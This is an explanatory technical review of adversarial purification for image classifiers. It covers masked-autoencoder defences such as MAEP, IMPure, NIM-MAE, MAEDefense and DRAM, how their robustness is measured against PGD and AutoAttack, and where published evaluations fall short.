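# Masked-Autoencoder and Other Generative Purifiers: Does a Defence Against One Adversarial Attack Transfer to Other Attacks and Classifiers?

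## What is an adversarial purifier, and what can its protection transfer to?

An adversarial purifier is a model that rewrites each image before it reaches an image classifier, to remove small malicious changes. Most purifiers are generative models, which learn from many examples what realistic images look like and can produce or repair them. *NADD* (2026), which proposes one such purifier, lists generative adversarial networks, autoregressive models, energy-based models and, more recently, diffusion models as the usual choices. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of an image, are also used.

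The malicious changes are usually too faint for a person to notice, and an ordinary classifier has almost no resistance to them. One example is a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, which is in last place on RobustBench's public leaderboard. It correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, when the attacker knows the network and can shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

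### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Training a classifier c means adjusting its weights until a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answers get worse, is small on the training images. An attacker turns this around: the weights stay fixed and the image moves. Starting from a clean image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that makes the loss as large as possible:

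maximise L(c(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

x′ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require x′ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and p specifies the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the original steps. For example, a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 norm is the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes,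 and a common budget for it is 0.5.

Neither of these budgets contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads a length of 0.5 evenly over them can change each by only about 2.3 steps, but could instead change a single value by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ attacker can't do. The ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8 steps at once, a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

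In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs. These limits are meant to keep any permitted change from altering what the picture shows. They concede that resisting such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

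Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a system labels correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images the system still labels correctly under one stated attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack could lower it. A high figure may therefore come from a robust system or a weak attack.

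The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to make the classifier's answer worse. It moves each value a small step in that direction, projects the result back inside the budget if necessary, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

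That was too optimistic about PGD in practice. Croce and Hein showed that a badly chosen step size, or a loss whose gradient vanishes when the classifier is very confident, can make a weak defence look strong. To address this, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack uses no gradients, only the classifier's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defences, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026)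 still describes it as the standard tool. AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, but 73.10% when the attack is adapted to an unusual component inside it.

### What a purifier has to do

The purifier P processes an image x before the classifier c labels it, so the output is c(P(x)). It is simplest to treat the two as one system, the pipeline. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) introduce a masked-autoencoder purifier called MAEP and set three requirements for P. An attacked image x′ should get the label that the classifier would have given the clean original x: c(P(x′)) = c(x). A clean image should keep its label: c(P(x)) = c(x). An ordinary image u unlike anything in the training set should also keep its label: c(P(u)) = c(u).

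A purifier can easily meet some of these requirements, but meeting all of them is hard. A purifier that returned every image unchanged would do no harm to clean or unfamiliar images, but it would stop no attack. One that redrew every image to resemble its training set might remove any perturbation, but it would probably ruin a photograph of an unfamiliar kind. The requirement about unfamiliar images is the easiest to overlook, because the usual clean-accuracy test draws its images from the same collection as the training set.

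Each equation compares the pipeline's answer with the classifier's own earlier answer rather than the correct label, so a purifier doesn't have to correct the classifier's ordinary mistakes. The ResNet-50 that Chen and Lu use for ImageNet classifies 80.85% of clean images correctly. A purifier that met all three requirements perfectly would keep the pipeline's accuracy at 80.85%, with or without an attack.

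The main rival approach, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem, which is also the attacker's, is to find the perturbation that makes the loss largest, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to make that worst-case loss small. In practice, the developer attacks the network continually while training it. The leading adversarially trained classifier on the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-94-16, correctly classifies 93.68% of images without attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255 when the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

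Adversarial training requires extra computation and lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with normally trained ones. For those built for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of a normal network of the same or a related architecture; for CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.47 points. Bunzel found a counterpart for 184 of the 186, but in about half the cases it had only a related architecture. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points. Most adversarially trained classifiers also resist only the attack they were trained against, according to *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) and, four years later, *NADD*.

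A purifier does not change the classifier's weights. If it works in front of any classifier, an operator can protect a network that someone else trained, protect several networks with one purifier, or replace the classifier later without rebuilding the defence. Nie and colleagues present this ability to work with any classifier as the main advantage of their purifier, DiffPure. They expect it to hold because DiffPure's generative model was trained only on clean images, without using any attack or classifier.

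But some purifiers, including MAEP, learn from pairs of clean and attacked images, with the attacked images made using a particular attack on a particular classifier. Whether such a purifier works against other attacks or with other classifiers has to be tested.

### Masked autoencoders and diffusion models

A masked autoencoder learns by filling gaps. In the original design, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), the procedure cuts an image into square patches and removes a random 75% of them. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 has 196 patches, of which 49 remain. An encoder network f turns the visible patches into lists of numbers that describe their content. A decoder network g receives these, together with placeholders at the positions of the missing patches, and outputs pixels. If M is a mask with 1 at every visible pixel and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙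 means multiplication pixel by pixel, training minimises the reconstruction loss

‖(1 − M) ⊙ (x − g(f(M ⊙ x)))‖

which is simply the error on the hidden part. The network earns no credit for copying what it was given.

The share of hidden patches, called the masking ratio, has to be high because neighbouring parts of a photograph are so alike. If the gaps were small, a network could fill them with nearby colours and learn little. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) contrasts the 75% masking ratio with the 15% of words that developers typically hide when training BERT, a language model, on the same principle. At 75%, the network learns how the parts of a scene belong together.

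Training with the loss above does not yet make a masked autoencoder a purifier, because that loss does not account for perturbations. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that a perturbation too faint to see was enough to spoil a masked autoencoder's reconstructions badly. To turn the model into a purifier, a designer has to either train it on attacked images or add a procedure that exploits this sensitivity.

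A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) gives the standard recipe, in which a fixed forward process adds a little random noise to an image at each of many steps, until hardly anything of the image is left. A convenient property of the arithmetic is that one can jump straight to step t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

Here x₀ is the original image and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so the image fades as noise replaces it. In training, the network learns to predict the noise from a noisy image and the step number. It can then run the process backwards, removing a little noise at a time. If the reverse process starts from pure noise, it generates a new image. Purifiers such as DiffPure instead add a moderate amount of noise to the attacked image, enough to drown out the perturbation but not the object in the picture, and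 run the reverse process from there.

A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise on each run, so its output varies slightly, whereas a masked autoencoder applied to the whole image, with nothing masked, gives the same output every time. The randomness may hinder an attacker, but it also makes it harder to measure how well the purifier works.

### Four things that "transfer" can mean

When researchers write that a purifier's protection transfers or generalises, they may have any of four changes in mind.

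One kind of transfer is to a different attack algorithm with the same perturbation budget. For example, a purifier trained on PGD examples at 8/255 may or may not stop Square Attack at 8/255, which finds perturbations without using gradients. Chen and Lu call this kind of transfer "attack generalization".

A change in the kind or size of the perturbation is a separate case, though it often goes by the same name. For example, a developer may train a purifier only on ℓ∞ attacks, and an attacker may then use an ℓ2 budget. As the CIFAR-10 arithmetic showed, an ℓ2 attacker can produce images that no ℓ∞ attacker at 8/255 could, so the purifier may face kinds of perturbation that were not in its training. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 is also a change of this type.

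The classifier may also change. An attacker computes a perturbation from the gradients of one particular network, so a purifier trained on such perturbations may be partly fitted to that network's weak spots. Even a purifier trained without a classifier could distort images in ways that lower one network's accuracy but not another's. Nie and colleagues therefore tested three families of classifier architecture.

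Finally, the image collection may change, as when a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 has to clean photographs from ImageNet. Chen and Lu call this "defense transferability". It is the hardest of the four changes to isolate, because a new collection nearly always requires a new classifier. A classifier with ten possible answers, for example, is of no use on ImageNet. Chen and Lu's test also used a higher resolution, and its main comparison used a budget of 4/255, where their CIFAR tests used 8/255. If protection drops in such a test, the change of images is only one possible cause.

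Attack transfer is different from defence transfer, in which protection persists in new conditions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, define attack transfer for an attacker who has full access to one system, the surrogate, and none to another, the target. The attacker computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and feeds it to the target unchanged. If the target errs, the attack has transferred. Both systems may be complete pipelines, c(P₁(x)) and c(P₂(x)), which share a classifier and differ only in the purifier.

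### What the attacker knows

A non-adaptive attacker computes the adversarial example against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker knows the purifier and attacks the whole pipeline, maximising L(c(P(x′)), y) instead of L(c(x′), y). A non-adaptive attack is therefore a case of attack transfer, with the bare classifier as surrogate and the pipeline as target. Wang and colleagues label non-adaptive PGD "easy to defend", which makes sense because the attacker has never tested the perturbation against the purifier meant to remove it.

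Even without a purifier, attacks succeed more often when the attacker has access to the target network. Against PGD at 8/255, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 64% of images correctly when the attacker had to craft the attack on a different network, and 46% when the attacker had the network itself. The leaderboard now lists their defence at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack with full access to the network.

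Researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Chen and Lu call the non-adaptive setting practical, and an outsider may indeed not know that a purifier is there. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that secrecy is weak protection, because operators may keep their own purifier private, but the general method is often published, and attackers can use a public version as a surrogate. Adaptive attacks on purifiers are also difficult. The attacker has to average gradients over several runs if the purifier is random (expectation over transformation, or EOT), and substitute an approximation if its gradient is unavailable (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). Croce and colleagues excluded randomised defences from their leaderboard because no standard attack measured them reliably, which leaves diffusion purifiers without a shared benchmark.

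A purifier's robustness figure means little unless one knows which attacker produced it, and the usual labels can hide this. In Chen and Lu's results for CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and AutoAttack at 8/255, an adversarially trained network scores 60.05% and MAEP in front of a normally trained one scores 88.73%. Attacking the classifier is a full-knowledge attack on the adversarially trained network, which has no other defence, but a non-adaptive attack on MAEP, because it ignores the purifier. The gap of nearly 29 points may therefore come partly from the purifier and partly from the attacker's ignorance of it, and only an adaptive attack on MAEP could separate the two.

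## How is a masked autoencoder trained to remove attacks?

The most direct way to turn a masked autoencoder into a purifier is to train it on attacked images and compare its output with the clean originals. The Masked AutoEncoder Purifier (MAEP) is trained this way. *Adversarial Masked Autoencoder Purifier with Defense Transferability* (Chen and Lu, 2025) presents the earlier of MAEP's two versions and gives most of the detail about its design.

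MAEP keeps the encoder f and decoder g of the original masked autoencoder, and its purifier P runs f and then g. Both are Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The patches are 2 × 2 pixels instead of the original 16 × 16, so a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image yields 256 of them.

### The loss

Each training example is a pair: a clean image x and an attacked version x′. A random mask M hides some of the patches. The network receives only the visible part of the attacked image, M ⊙ x′, and outputs a complete image. Training minimises

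‖M ⊙ (x − g(f(M ⊙ x′)))‖ + ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (x − g(f(M ⊙ x′)))‖

Both terms compare the network's output with the clean image. The left-hand term, the purification loss, measures the error on the visible patches, which the network receives in attacked form. Chen and Lu took this loss from DISCO, a purifier trained on pairs of attacked and clean images without masking. The right-hand term, the reconstruction loss, measures the error on the hidden patches. It differs from the loss of an ordinary masked autoencoder only in that the network has to predict the hidden patches from attacked visible ones.

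Suppose an image has just four pixels, with clean values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, might change them to (0.23, 0.37, 0.57, 0.83). If pixels 1 and 3 are visible, the network receives 0.23 and 0.57 and nothing from the other two. Say that it outputs (0.21, 0.45, 0.59, 0.74). The purification term is

|0.2 − 0.21| + |0.6 − 0.59| = 0.02

and the reconstruction term is

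|0.4 − 0.45| + |0.8 − 0.74| = 0.11

for a total loss of 0.13. The attack had shifted the two visible pixels by 0.06 between them, so the network has removed two thirds of it there. Its errors on the hidden pixels are larger because it had to guess them.

Adding up the errors over all four pixels, ignoring the mask, gives the same total. This is true in general, as Chen and Lu note, because they use the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute differences) and give the two terms equal weight. The whole loss then reduces to ‖x − g(f(M ⊙ x′))‖, where the mask is applied only to the network's input.

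Replacing the ℓ1 loss with squared error lowered MAEP's robust accuracy from 88.73% to 69.72%. Chen and Lu ran their ablations, which are trials with one part of the design changed, on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and non-adaptive AutoAttack at 8/255. In the four-pixel example, the error on pixel 4 is six times the error on pixel 1, so it counts six times as much under ℓ1 but 36 times as much under squared error. Training with squared error therefore concentrates on large errors, even though an adversarial perturbation consists entirely of small changes.

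### Masking in training but not in use

During training, MAEP hides half of the patches, but in use the network receives the whole attacked image. This makes sense because a slightly perturbed patch still contains far more information about the original than a missing one. The network can accept all the patches after training on half of them because each patch comes with a code for its position, so the number of patches doesn't have to be fixed.

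Still, the network then works under conditions it was not trained on. The first version of MAEP has an optional extra stage to address this, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a network's existing weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Chen and Lu freeze the encoder and decoder, add the new weights to the decoder, and train those on unmasked attacked images. Because no patches are hidden, the reconstruction term is zero and only the purification loss remains.

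The extra stage takes about ten minutes on two V100 graphics processors, after about a day for the main training. It raises robust accuracy from 88.73% to 89.40% and lowers clean accuracy from 92.30% to 92.13%. Another table in the same paper gives 88.94% robust and 92.51% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same arrangement, so the gain may be smaller. Conventional fine-tuning gave 84.70% robust accuracy, which is worse than no fine-tuning.

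### Which part of the loss does the work

Chen and Lu also tried masked reconstruction alone, without the purification term on visible patches. Robust accuracy was 61.46%, compared with 88.73% for the full loss. The comparison is harder to interpret because they say the reconstruction-only design has a second stage that fine-tunes it to purify attacked images, and they don't make clear whether the 61.46% was measured before or after that stage.

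The opposite trial is easier to interpret. It uses a masking ratio of 0, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so only the purification loss remains. The top left number in this table is the result, and the others come from varying the masking ratio and the patch size.

| Patch size (pixels) | Nothing hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 86.80 | 84.40 | 88.73 | 78.70 |
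| 4 × 4 | 84.90 | 85.10 | 80.20 | 62.55 |
| 8 × 8 | 63.99 | 60.31 | 55.75 | 67.00 |

*MAEP's robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under non-adaptive AutoAttack at 8/255, from Chen and Lu's first version.*

Most of the purifier's robust accuracy comes from the purification loss, which reaches 86.80% without any masking. Hiding half the patches adds 1.93 points, but this gain depends on the masking ratio and patch size. Hiding a quarter of the patches makes the purifier worse than hiding none, and at a patch size of 4, hiding half lowers robust accuracy by nearly five points. Of the nine masked settings in the table, only three have higher robust accuracy than the unmasked purifier with the same patch size.

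Chen and Lu averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds, but as far as they report, they repeated only the test, not the training. They also give no spread for MAEP. Training the same purifier twice could produce a two-point difference.

Masking affected clean accuracy more consistently, raising it in eight of the nine settings. At a patch size of 2, clean accuracy rose from 90.49% with nothing hidden to 92.30% with half the patches hidden.

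Patch size matters more than masking. Enlarging the patches from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 pixels at a 50% masking ratio lowers robust accuracy by 33 points. Part of the reason may be that an 8 × 8 patch is a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image's width, which leaves a large hole to fill, but large patches do badly even when the network masks none of them. Chen and Lu argue that the original masked autoencoder needs a difficult task to learn useful descriptions of images, which further training can adapt to classification. A purifier has to return accurate pixels, and the large patches that suit the original purpose make this harder.

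Other losses failed. One was adapted from TRADES, an adversarial-training method that trains a classifier to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. This loss penalised changes to clean images and differences between the purified clean image and the purified attacked one, but robust accuracy was only 0.85%. A network can make the loss small by returning every image unchanged, because the first penalty is then zero and the second reflects only the tiny perturbation. That may well be what happened, since clean accuracy was 94.75%, almost the same as the undefended classifier's 94.78%.

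### What happens to a clean image

MAEP never receives a clean image in training, so it is not obvious why it should leave clean images alone in use. Chen and Lu offer an argument. Write the attacked image as x′ = x + δ, where no value in δ exceeds the budget. A good purifier turns x′ back into x, so the correction it makes, P(x′) − x′, is roughly −δ. Since x is very close to x′, they reason, the purifier should make about the same correction to x:

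P(x) − x ≈ P(x′) − x′ ≈ −δ

A clean image would then come out as x − δ, the original with the attack applied in reverse. Since an attack raises the classifier's loss, its reverse should do little harm.

The problem with this approximation is that it ignores the difference between x and x′, which is about as large as the correction it is meant to estimate. In the four-pixel example, the attack raised the first pixel from 0.20 to 0.23, and a perfect purifier would return it to 0.20. On Chen and Lu's reasoning, the purifier would also lower a clean 0.20 by 0.03, to 0.17. But one could just as well argue that nearly identical inputs should give nearly identical outputs, so a clean 0.20 would stay at 0.20. Both arguments start from the closeness of x and x′ but reach incompatible conclusions, so only measurements on a trained purifier can show which, if either, is right.

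Chen and Lu tested the argument without a purifier. They used PGD to compute perturbations for CIFAR-10 training images, applied them in reverse, and gave the results to an undefended ResNet-18, which classified 89.94% correctly. They compared this with a figure of 95.16% for purified attacked images, but because the test used no purifier, that figure is presumably the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The test therefore shows that a purifier that reversed the attack on clean images would lower clean accuracy by about five points. It does not show whether MAEP does this.

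Some of MAEP's results fit the argument. When it purifies clean CIFAR-10 images, the output has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.24 decibels relative to the originals, so each value typically changes by about 5 steps out of 255, which is comparable to an attack of at most 8 steps. When Chen and Lu trained and tested MAEP on CIFAR-100, it scored higher on attacked images (76.22%) than on clean ones (73.67%), as one would expect of a purifier that subtracts an attack even when there isn't one.

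On CIFAR-10, though, the order is reversed, with 92.30% on clean images and 88.73% on attacked ones. The second version of the paper also gives slight smoothing as an example of MAEP's effect on a clean image. Smoothing would change pixel values too, but the change need not be related to the direction of an attack. Neither version reports a direct test, which would compare P(x) − x with −δ on the same images.

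Training on attacked images alone seems to reduce clean accuracy somewhat. A loss that also penalised changes to clean images gave 94.74% clean accuracy, practically the same as with no purifier, but only 82.73% robust accuracy.

### The unnamed training attack and the second version

Neither version of the paper says which attack produced the training images, what its budget was, or which classifier Chen and Lu computed it against. PGD is a reasonable guess, because both versions list it with AutoAttack among the experimental settings and it reappears in the reversed-attack test.

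This is a serious gap in a paper that claims "attack generalization". If the training images were made with PGD, testing on PGD doesn't measure transfer, and testing on AutoAttack measures it only partly, because AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD. If they were made with AutoAttack, the headline figure of 88.73% comes from testing the autoencoder on the same attack it was trained on.

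Chen and Lu later revised the paper, giving it a new title, *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, and a new argument. In the first version, they presented MAEP as a purifier whose protection carries over to other attacks and datasets. In the second, they mainly criticise diffusion purifiers, arguing that these damage a classifier's ability to handle unfamiliar images, especially those with altered colours, and they use MAEP as the counterexample. They dropped the LoRA stage and the experiments on patch size and masking ratio, but kept MAEP's main results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 unchanged.

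The most useful addition is the statement that the tests use a non-adaptive setting. The first version didn't say whether the attacker knew about the purifier, so a reader could have thought 88.73% was a much stronger result than it is.

The second version also omits the claim that MAEP was the first purifier based on a masked autoencoder. That claim was wrong, because at least two others date from 2023.

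### IMPure and DIR

One of the two is IMPure, which Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, also trained on attacked images with clean targets. They were concerned that a purifier might leave part of a perturbation behind. In a simple linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the strongest attack with budget ε shifts the output by about εmn. Shrinking the perturbation everywhere to a fraction s of its size leaves a shift of about sεmn, and so does removing it from all but a fraction s of the image. Because n is very large for an image, even a small remainder can change the label.

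The IMPure paper concludes that a purifier should rebuild each patch without relying on that patch's own attacked pixels. IMPure divides the patches into groups, encodes each group separately, and has the decoder rebuild each group with the help of the others. It then assembles the rebuilt groups into a complete image. MAEP, by contrast, receives every attacked patch when in use and can copy from it.

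In practice, IMPure obscures a group with random noise, added both to the image and to the encoder's output, rather than erasing it completely. Erasing lost too much of the picture, and Liu and colleagues got better results overall with noise.

IMPure's training loss combines the pixel error with a second error measured inside VGG-19, a separate pre-trained classifier that stays fixed. Before the second error is computed, some of the attacked image is mixed back into the purified one, so that the network learns to produce images that tolerate a leftover perturbation. Training does not change the classifiers that IMPure protects.

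Liu and colleagues drew ten training images from each ImageNet category and attacked them with the same nine methods they used for testing. The attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, and attacks with a fixed budget used 16/255. On images that a ResNet-v2-101 had classified correctly before any attack, the pipeline's accuracy was 87.54% with no attack and 57.52% to 83.96% under the nine attacks.

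These figures don't measure transfer to new attacks, so a smaller experiment trained IMPure on three of the methods and tested it on four others. Accuracy was about 2 points lower than in the main test for two versions of APGD, the improved PGD inside AutoAttack. It was 6 and 10 points lower for two attacks designed to transfer between classifiers. Some of the drop may come from training for 30 passes through the data instead of 100. All seven attacks also use the classifier's gradients, so even the new ones were related to the training attacks.

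In the same paper, Liu and colleagues compare IMPure with DIR, a defence that erases parts of an image and restores them with a trained network. They trained DIR themselves according to its developers' instructions, but they do not say whether the training used attacked images, random noise or a classifier. In front of an Inception V3 classifier, DIR scored 64.02% on clean images and 58.92% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 75.00% for IMPure. They attribute DIR's lower scores to the erasure, which removes a lot of information from high-resolution images.

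### Training on random noise

Another way to avoid depending on a particular attack is to train on random noise. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces NIM-MAE, a masked autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise over the whole image instead of masking, so that it learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one. NIM-MAE uses no attacked images at any stage, although Chen and Lu classify it as adversarial training.

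At test time, the defence adds noise to the incoming image and then removes it with the trained encoder and decoder. The hope is that this also removes the attack, since noise with a standard deviation of 70 steps out of 255 is 17.5 times as large as an attack of 4 steps. You et al. varied the amount of noise during training, because a network trained at one level reconstructed images poorly at others. An operator can therefore set the noise level after training, and so choose how much accuracy on clean images to give up for robustness.

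This design includes its own classifier, which starts from the pre-trained encoder's weights and then trains on images that have already been noised and denoised, while the purifier stays fixed. Because the robustness figures were measured with a classifier trained for this purifier, they give little evidence of how well the purifier would work with a classifier that wasn't.

You et al. compared noise with masking on ImageNet, using white-box attacks at 4/255 and the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. Without a purifier, both classifiers fell to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

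| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder, 75% of patches hidden | 44.96 | 2.58 |
| NIM-MAE, noise of 70 steps | 78.68 | 23.24 |
| NIM-MAE, noise of 140 steps | 70.69 | 33.70 |

The comparison somewhat favours NIM-MAE, because only its classifier had trained on reconstructed images. But the masked autoencoder's reconstructions were also further from the originals than NIM-MAE's, even when NIM-MAE had to reconstruct images too noisy for a person to recognise. Together with MAEP's ablations, this suggests that filling in missing patches is a poor way to remove a perturbation, and that learning to correct visible pixels matters more.

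*Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had introduced DMAE, which combines masking and denoising, a few months earlier. DMAE adds Gaussian noise to an image, hides 75% of the patches, and trains the network to produce the clean original. The loss covers both visible and hidden patches. MAEP uses the same form of loss, but with an attack instead of the noise and absolute error instead of squared error.

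DMAE is not a purifier, however. Wu and colleagues discard the decoder after this training and turn the encoder into a classifier, which they fine-tune on noisy labelled images. It labels many noisy copies of each input and returns the most common answer. This procedure, randomised smoothing, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If p₁ is the probability of the correct label under noise of standard deviation σ, and p₂ that of the runner-up, no change with an ℓ2 length below

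R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32. On ImageNet, DMAE's larger model classified 73.6% of images correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. The guarantee covers every attack within that radius, whatever the attacker knows, but it belongs to this one classifier and can't move to another.

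### MAEDefense

The other masked-autoencoder purifier from 2023 is *MAEDefense*, which Lyu, Wu and colleagues say "requires no external training". This means that it learns from neither attacks nor noise and leaves the classifier unchanged. The defence splits the attacked image into two complementary masked images, so that whatever is hidden in one is visible in the other. It then reconstructs both and combines them with a pixel-by-pixel weighted average. The two masks hide half the image on average, so the network has more to work from than in You and colleagues' trial with 75% hidden.

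## How can a masked autoencoder repair an image without training on attacks?

MAEDefense runs the attacked image through a masked autoencoder and gives the classifier the result. Another way to avoid training on attacks is to use the autoencoder only to measure reconstruction loss, which is its error in predicting an image's hidden patches. An autoencoder trained on clean images has a fairly low loss on clean images and a high loss on attacked ones. The defender can therefore adjust the pixels of an incoming image in small steps until the loss falls, then give the adjusted image to the classifier. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

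This is much like running PGD for the defence, except that it aims to lower the autoencoder's loss rather than raise the classifier's. The defender doesn't need the correct label, because the reconstruction loss only compares parts of the image with predictions made from its other parts.

### DRAM

*Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) presents DRAM, an early version of this defence built from an autoencoder trained on about a million clean ImageNet photographs. DRAM has a detector and a repair procedure, which can run in parallel.

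The detector compares incoming images' reconstruction losses with those of clean images, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the two sets come from the same distribution. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 20% of clean images, it detected 82% of attacked images on average across eight attacks. The rate was 98.37% for PGD at 16/255, but only 57.39% for the Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1. A 20% false-alarm rate is high if most images are harmless. Tsai and colleagues don't say how many loss values each test compares, so it is unclear whether the detector can judge a single image.

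To repair an attacked image x′, DRAM looks for a correction r that makes the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

minimise L_rec(x′ + r) over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

It starts from a random r and takes small signed gradient steps, as PGD does. The printed update rule adds the gradient's sign where it should subtract it, presumably by mistake. Tsai and colleagues tested the repair on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one.

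| Attack | Ordinary | Ordinary + DRAM | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained + DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.00 | 21.34 | 20.38 | 23.21 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.00 | 13.12 | 8.83 | 11.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 1 | 0.84 | 41.79 | 40.82 | 43.75 |
| AutoAttack, budget not stated | 0.10 | 22.40 | 16.08 | 24.84 |

*Robust accuracy (%) on ImageNet under attacks on the classifier alone, from Tsai and colleagues.*

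DRAM brings the ordinary network up to about the level of the adversarially trained one, or slightly above it. But as with MAEP, the comparison is uneven because the attacker ignored the purifier. Tsai and colleagues also do not report accuracy on clean images after repair, so any loss of accuracy on those images is unknown.

They did try what they call a defence-aware attack, which looks for an image that fools the classifier and also has a low reconstruction loss:

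maximise L(c(x′), y) − λ · L_rec(x′)

As they raised λ from 0 to 6, the attack became weaker. They concluded that an attacker can't fool the classifier and the autoencoder at once, and that DRAM is therefore robust to adaptive attacks.

This attack computes the classification loss on x′, the image before repair, but the classifier receives the image after repair. Tsai and colleagues didn't test an attack on the whole pipeline. Their result is also a warning sign, because an attacker who knows about the defence can always ignore it by setting λ to 0, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never do worse than a non-adaptive one.

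Croce, Gowal and colleagues made this point a year earlier in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation on each incoming image or adapt the model to it. DRAM came later and was not included, but one of the nine, by Mao and colleagues, repairs images in much the same way, using a different loss that measures whether altered copies of an image get similar descriptions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy fell from a reported 63.83% to 58.4%, slightly below the 59.4% of the same classifier without the repair. A defence by Shi and colleagues fell from 51.02% to 3.7%.

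### How an attack shifts attention

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses the same kind of repair, but adds a theory of why attacks spoil the reconstruction. Dou and colleagues look for the cause in attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates patches to one another. Each layer computes a matrix

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

from two sets of numbers, Q and K, that describe the patches, with d numbers per patch in each. Every row of A belongs to one patch and contains weights that add up to 1. They determine how much that patch draws on each of the others. To fill in a hidden patch, the decoder gives the largest weights to the visible patches that seem most relevant.

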